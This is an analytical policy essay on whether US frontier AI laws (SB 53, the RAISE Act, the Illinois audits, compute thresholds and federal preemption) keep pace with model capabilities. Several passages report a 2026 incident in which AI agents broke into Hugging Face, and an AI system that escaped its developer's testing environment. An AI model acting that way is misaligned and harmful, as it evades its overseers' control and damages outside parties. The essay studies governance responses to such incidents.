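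Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In 2025 Anthropic had praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates", so its position has moved a long way in little more than a year.

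In the United States, the measures that have become law mostly extend what leading companies were already doing, though Illinois's audits are a partial exception. Proposals to give the government a new kind of power have not yet become law.

### Measuring the lag

The White House announced the companies' first voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023. California's SB 53 turned some of them into legal duties when it took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over 29 months later.

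The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, gives a rough idea of how far AI advanced in the meantime. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto. The table applies that rate to the main legal steps, and the figures for 2027 and 2028 assume that it continues.

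| Step | Date | Months since the first promises | Rise in the index since the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | September 2024 | 14 | 0 |
| SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 29 | About 18 points |
| RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 41 | About 32 points |
| Illinois audits begin | January 2028 | 53 | About 46 points |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 5 points above the previous best. The expected rise between the veto and the first Illinois audits is about nine times that 5-point gain.

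The comparison shows that lawmakers are working with old evidence. A legislator who voted for the Illinois audit in 2026 had seen what that year's models could do, but the first auditors will examine companies whose models may be some 20 points better. The laws are also taking longer to come into effect. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, while the RAISE Act will have taken about a year and the Illinois audits eighteen months. The waits have grown partly because harder duties need more preparation, but the models have kept improving in the meantime.

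The comparison cannot show how much more dangerous the models have become, because the index measures performance on tests, and a point gained in mathematics may add nothing to the risk of a biological attack. The strength of a law has no scale, so nobody can calculate how many points the law is behind the models.

A law can also keep up with better models without anyone amending it. SB 53 requires a company to assess each new frontier model under the company's own framework, whatever the model can do. The drawback is that the company decides how much stricter the framework should become.

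Rising capabilities still make Dror's condition harder to meet if they raise the standard that governance has to reach. The wait for satisfactory results is then

(satisfactory score − present score) ÷ (yearly improvement − yearly rise in the satisfactory score).

A policy that is 10 points short of a fixed standard and gains 2 points a year will meet it in five years. If more capable models raise the standard by 1 point a year, the policy will need ten years, and if they raise it by 2, it will never become satisfactory. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that the standard is rising slowly, because organisations take a long time to put new abilities to use. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence against this, since AI agents caused harm during testing, before anyone had put them to use.

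### The case that the pace is acceptable

Twenty-nine months is quick for legislation. The EU's general data protection law took more than six years to go from the Commission's proposal in 2012 to application in 2018. Within three years of the first frontier AI promises, three large American states had passed frontier AI laws, each adding something that the others lacked or had given up. The laws also have effects beyond those states, and Davis Wright Tremaine argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice.

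Acting faster in 2024 might also have produced the wrong rules. A California Legislature committee analysis quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". Lawmakers now have evidence that nobody could have cited during the 2024 debate on SB 1047. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin supported the FRONTIER Act by pointing to an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

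SB 1047 might not have helped in that case either. Even if it had covered OpenAI's models, its 72-hour deadline to report an incident would have started only when the company learned enough to suspect one, and OpenAI did not connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents until 19 July.

Audits may also need the extra time, because they depend on skilled auditors and few people outside the companies have experience checking frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act would require a federal watchdog to report every year on the market for independent assessors and on whether they are really independent of the industry, which suggests that its drafters did not assume there would be enough good ones.

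### The case that it is too slow

The warning against haste comes with another, that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". Events in 2026 gave some support to this second warning too. The Illinois audits will begin about eighteen months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Under SB 1047, auditors would have started work about six months before it. They might have missed the problem, but in examining OpenAI's internal controls they would have had good reason to ask why the company was not running its monitors on hacking tests.

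The remaining gap is also large. If the timetable holds, by January 2028 three years of small steps will have restored a weaker form of one part of the bill that California's legislature approved in 2024. No American state will have the bill's duty of care or its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

AI companies are also using their models to build new ones, so new models may soon arrive faster than any legislature can respond. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 five months later, in November. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days implies that he thinks a couple of months could make a difference to safety. The gap between the governor's signature and the start of the Illinois audit is six to nine times as long as that wait.

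### What rate would be enough

Defenders of the present pace should be willing to say how slow progress would have to be to prove them wrong. A fair standard might be that at least one major jurisdiction brings a new safety duty into force each year, none weakens an existing duty, and a serious incident leads to a relevant duty within about two years. American states are on course to meet the first two parts through January 2028. The third will be harder, because it would require a binding rule on developers' dangerous internal tests by the middle of 2028, and no state has passed one that clearly covers tests like OpenAI's.

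To satisfy critics, a rule must take effect before the next generation of models makes it out of date, which now means within months. No legislature can amend its statutes that often. A regulator could act that quickly if it had standing powers to tighten requirements by regulation or to suspend a model while it investigated. Creating such a regulator would be a large step, but it would then allow quick small steps, so anyone who accepts Lindblom's argument about speed has a good reason to support it.

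The European AI Office already has some of these powers. The nearest American equivalent is New York's new office, which can write rules but has no general power to block a model. From January 2027 it could start to show whether a regulator moves faster than a legislature, if it uses its rules to demand more of developers and not just to clarify the paperwork.

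## Whether building on the present rules makes their gaps permanent

Slow progress would matter less if each small step left the way open for the next. Entrenchment is the opposite danger: a rule becomes harder to change because people have adopted it and built on it. The argument that this is happening to frontier AI governance runs roughly as follows:

1. The present base has gaps.
2. Legislators copy the base, gaps included, into new laws.
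3. The copied rules gain defenders and displace better alternatives.
4. So the gaps last.

The present rules have gaps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 had for half a year required developers to report critical safety incidents. Yet the state said that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because of late amendments, which the California Legislature's analysis says narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures somebody.

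The claims that weak rules are copied and that they displace better ones need more evidence. Having defenders does not by itself entrench a rule, because they may also want it stricter. A weak rule can displace a better one even without defenders, if legislators have little time and think they have already dealt with the matter. A temporary gap can also be dangerous, because a disaster could happen before it is closed.

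### The compute threshold

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model. California's is 10²⁶ operations. CSIS traces the high thresholds in American bills to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept the number. It appears in SB 1047, SB 53, the final version of New York's RAISE Act and a pending bill in Massachusetts.

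The number stayed in use after the rule it came from had ended, which is good evidence of copying. Legislators also copied the general design. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, which casts doubt on that threshold (Kaplan, 2026). He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

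Forecasters had mostly worried about the opposite problem, that too many models would qualify. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European training compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* came closer to what happened. It argues that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still catching older, less efficient ones, and that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, the computation needed to match a 10²⁶ model after *t* months is

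10²⁶ × 2^(−t/16).

By December 2026, 38 months after Biden's order, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 using about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many. The true rate of improvement may be quite different, but any steady gain in efficiency would eventually reduce the operations needed by as much.

Counting later training does not close the gap. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a model that took 7 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold. But Kaplan's figure also includes later training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

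Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may be another way to stay below the regulatory threshold. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, but CSIS notes that the final text does not mention distilled models.

SB 53's duties for a powerful model below the threshold depend on whether the company has also trained a model above it. The table assumes the company has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

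| Duty under SB 53 | Company has also trained a model above 10²⁶ | Company has not |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, but only for models above the line | No |
| Publish a report on releasing this model | No | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using this model internally | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents involving this model | Encouraged, not required | No |
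| Protect staff who warn of catastrophic risk | Yes, if the risk comes from a model above the line | Not under this law |

Anthropic is probably in the middle column, since Kaplan wrote "most" rather than "all". One commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Mythos and Fable used more than 10²⁶ operations and that several Opus models used fewer. If that is right, California requires Anthropic to have a safety framework but does not require it to cover most of the company's recent models.

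Anthropic may well treat those models just as carefully. But SB 53 was valuable largely because it stopped companies from quietly abandoning practices they already followed, and it doesn't do that for those models.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the law covers. A company must report a new frontier model's languages and intended uses, among other things, but doesn't have to disclose how much computation went into it. If the company publishes no report, it may have broken the law, or the model may have used too little computation to be covered.

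The gap is much smaller in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower and the AI Office can designate models below it. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's post, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, and urged regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. California kept the filter but, contrary to this advice, dropped SB 1047's power to adjust it by regulation.

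In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The gap it foresaw does not include frontier models from the largest companies.

The threshold is weaker evidence that copied rules gain defenders. A company with models just below the threshold has a reason to keep it where it is, but Anthropic itself disclosed the problem.

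Finding a better measure is a more serious obstacle. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss, being measured before later training, takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A law that switched from computation to loss would leave out training that SB 53 now counts.

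California doesn't have to wait for a perfect measure, however. It could lower the number, or copy the European power to designate individual models.

### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

A company could promise "We will not release a model that fails this test" or "We will consider the results of this test before release." Before 2026, breaking the stricter promise would have embarrassed the company. Now the Attorney General could also sue, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the looser one.

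The financial incentive is weak, though, since the maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. If a company could earn much more than the fine by releasing a model early, the fine gives it little reason either to weaken its framework or to comply with it. The federal draft of June 2026 would have allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, so a month-long breach could have cost $30 million. Fines of that size would give companies a much stronger reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to promise less.

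The evidence so far does not clearly show that the duty weakened frameworks. Anthropic loosened its pause pledge in 2024 and OpenAI added an exception to its framework in 2025, both before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic's withdrawal of the pledge and Meta's retreat came in the months after the law took effect. With two cases before the law and two after, the weakening looks much like a trend that was already under way, although four cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

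Some promises, such as xAI's, were already vague in December 2025, before the duty applied. Companies could anticipate the law by then, but they also had other reasons to be vague, such as being unsure what their next models would need.

Anthropic's new policy contains evidence for both sides. The company promised regular risk reports and outside reviews of its procedures knowing that California could enforce those promises, which a company trying to promise as little as possible would not have done. But these are mainly promises to produce and check documents, while keeping the pledge it dropped could have meant losing its place in the market. An enforceable duty might push companies towards promises they are sure they can keep, but so might competition, and Anthropic's explanation for dropping the pledge was about its competitors.

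Researchers will be able to test this better in a year or two, because SB 53 requires companies to publish material changes to their frameworks. They could label these changes, and those from before 2026, as stricter, looser or vaguer, and compare the two groups. Ideally, the people doing the labeling wouldn't know the dates.

The law's lack of content standards is probably a bigger problem than its penalties. A company's framework must describe how it approaches ten topics, including danger thresholds, cybersecurity and outside assessment. But the legislature's analysts wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, so a company could address all ten topics and commit itself to very little.

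The state could set a minimum for what companies promise, which would largely remove the incentive to promise less. Companies could still weaken their promises, but only down to the minimum, and higher penalties would then do much more good than harm.

California has not yet decided how much detail to demand. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

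### Preemption as a cap or a minimum

A law can also displace alternatives by forbidding them. When Congress legislates on a matter that states already regulate, it can bar states from demanding more than the federal rule, or it can set a minimum that states may exceed. Federal rules on medical privacy, for example, generally leave stricter state laws in force.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 and have since revised, would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use the models. According to Roll Call, Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. The draft itself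 did not distinguish between federalizing these laws and preempting them. It would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the present minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

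By Steinhauser's test, the draft did reasonably well on frontier safety, at least at first, because it had higher penalties and stronger audits than the state laws. Its main drawback would have appeared later, when a state found a new problem and could not act on it. If the draft had become law at the end of 2026, the cap would have lasted until the end of 2029. Anthropic took five months to go from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, and at that pace a company would release about seven generations of models in those three years.

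In 2025 Congress considered capping state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium, but dropped it. Governors signed all three state frontier laws after that. If the moratorium had passed, Trahan would probably have had no state frontier laws in force to federalise.

The argument for a cap is still serious. Developers sell much the same model everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. If that state is California, Texans have no vote on those rules. A federal minimum would not change that. Companies could also face several sets of deadlines and reports for a single model, which would take up safety staff's time as well as lawyers'.

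California accepts this reasoning within its own borders, since SB 53 stops cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models, and few people would want 400 local versions. The case for a cap therefore depends on whether the body imposing it can be relied on to keep improving the rule. California's legislature has passed bills on frontier safety or AI auditing in each of the last three years, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier safety law. A cap from Congress would be much more likely to freeze the rules than one from California.

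### The case that law can be tightened

Defenders of small steps can reply that weak rules have often led to stronger ones. Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. SB 53 then required companies to follow those frameworks, and Illinois also required an auditor. If legislators had waited for a complete system, they might still have passed nothing.

California's response to the events of 2026 supports this reply. After the Hugging Face break-in, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the original, stronger one. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

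The agencies' recommendations came out two months later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies;
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting;
- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
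- let it cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input.

The shutdown proposal is particularly hard to reconcile with the entrenchment argument. A CSIS analysis covering the period to June 2026 found that the proposal had lost support and that none of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it. By November, the governor who had vetoed it was promoting a version of it. Passing SB 53 without a shutdown requirement evidently had not ruled one out permanently.

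These are still only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Californian bills usually take effect the January after they pass (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Acting sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or emergency powers. A law passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, almost a year and a half after the break-in. The federal task force that challenges state AI laws could delay it further.

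*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by experts Governor Newsom had convened, argues from the early history of the internet that first choices about a technology and its governance can have lasting effects. Such path dependence is a reason to make rules early, while companies' habits are still forming, but it is equally a reason to worry about a bad first rule. The experts favoured an approach they called "trust but verify".

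Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write better rules.

That is a good defence of a modest first law, provided the law produces the evidence. So far, the most useful evidence has come from elsewhere. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the break-in themselves, and Kaplan volunteered the figures on training computation. California may be about to correct its rules, but mostly because of things it would not have learned through those rules. If the companies had kept quiet, the same gaps would probably have looked much less urgent.

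### Whether a step makes the next one cheaper

Nobody can know in advance which gaps will last, but legislators can ask whether a proposed step would make the next improvement easier or harder to achieve, considering the votes, time, evidence and money it would need.

Suppose a small step brings a benefit *a* at once, and changes the chance of a larger reform, worth *B*, from *p* to *q*. Its total value is

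a + (q − p) × B.

If a small step is worth 5 and a larger reform 50, the small step is worth taking unless it lowers the chance of the reform by more than 10 percentage points. Nobody has these numbers for AI, but the example shows how two people could agree that a law would improve matters and still disagree about passing it, because one of them expects it to reduce the pressure for larger reform.

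Review clauses make the rules easier to change if somebody can act on the review, as a state agency could have under SB 1047. A stronger clause would bring the recommended threshold into force unless the legislature voted against it, so the old one would not stay in place through inaction. A review without such power, like the one in SB 53, may even make change harder, since legislators can tell critics to wait for the report. Its recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, will be an early test. If they do not deal with frontier models below 10²⁶, the clause will have failed in its purpose.

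Expiry dates suit caps and exemptions better than duties. When a cap on state law expires, states regain their powers unless Congress votes again, but when a safety duty expires, its supporters have to get it passed again. Renewal can stall even when few people object to a law's aim, as happened with a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. The June draft would have extended that law, after political objections to an agency in the Department of Homeland Security had helped to hold up a long-term renewal.

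Incident reporting usually makes later rules easier to pass, because it gives legislators evidence and places little burden on a company until something goes wrong. But a system that misses important incidents could make later rules harder to pass. California's first yearly summary, due in January 2027, could leave out the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026. A short list would then wrongly suggest that little had gone wrong. Requiring reports of near misses and of incidents involving models below the compute threshold would make the summaries much harder to misread.

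Audits teach people how to check developers, and any stricter standard will need people with that expertise. Two 2026 California laws help build it, though neither requires developers to undergo audits. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by 1 May 2027, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029.

SB 813 could also give companies a reason to defend a weak standard. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability. Companies that have paid for an audit will want it to keep counting in court, and may resist tougher criteria that make the old result look inadequate. The state could raise the standard more easily if each approval lasted only a year or two.

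Illinois's mandatory audits carry a similar risk, because a company could pass by following a framework that requires little of it. Legislators could reduce that risk by making auditors list every commitment that was too vague to check. The lists would show legislators which parts of the frameworks most need a state standard.
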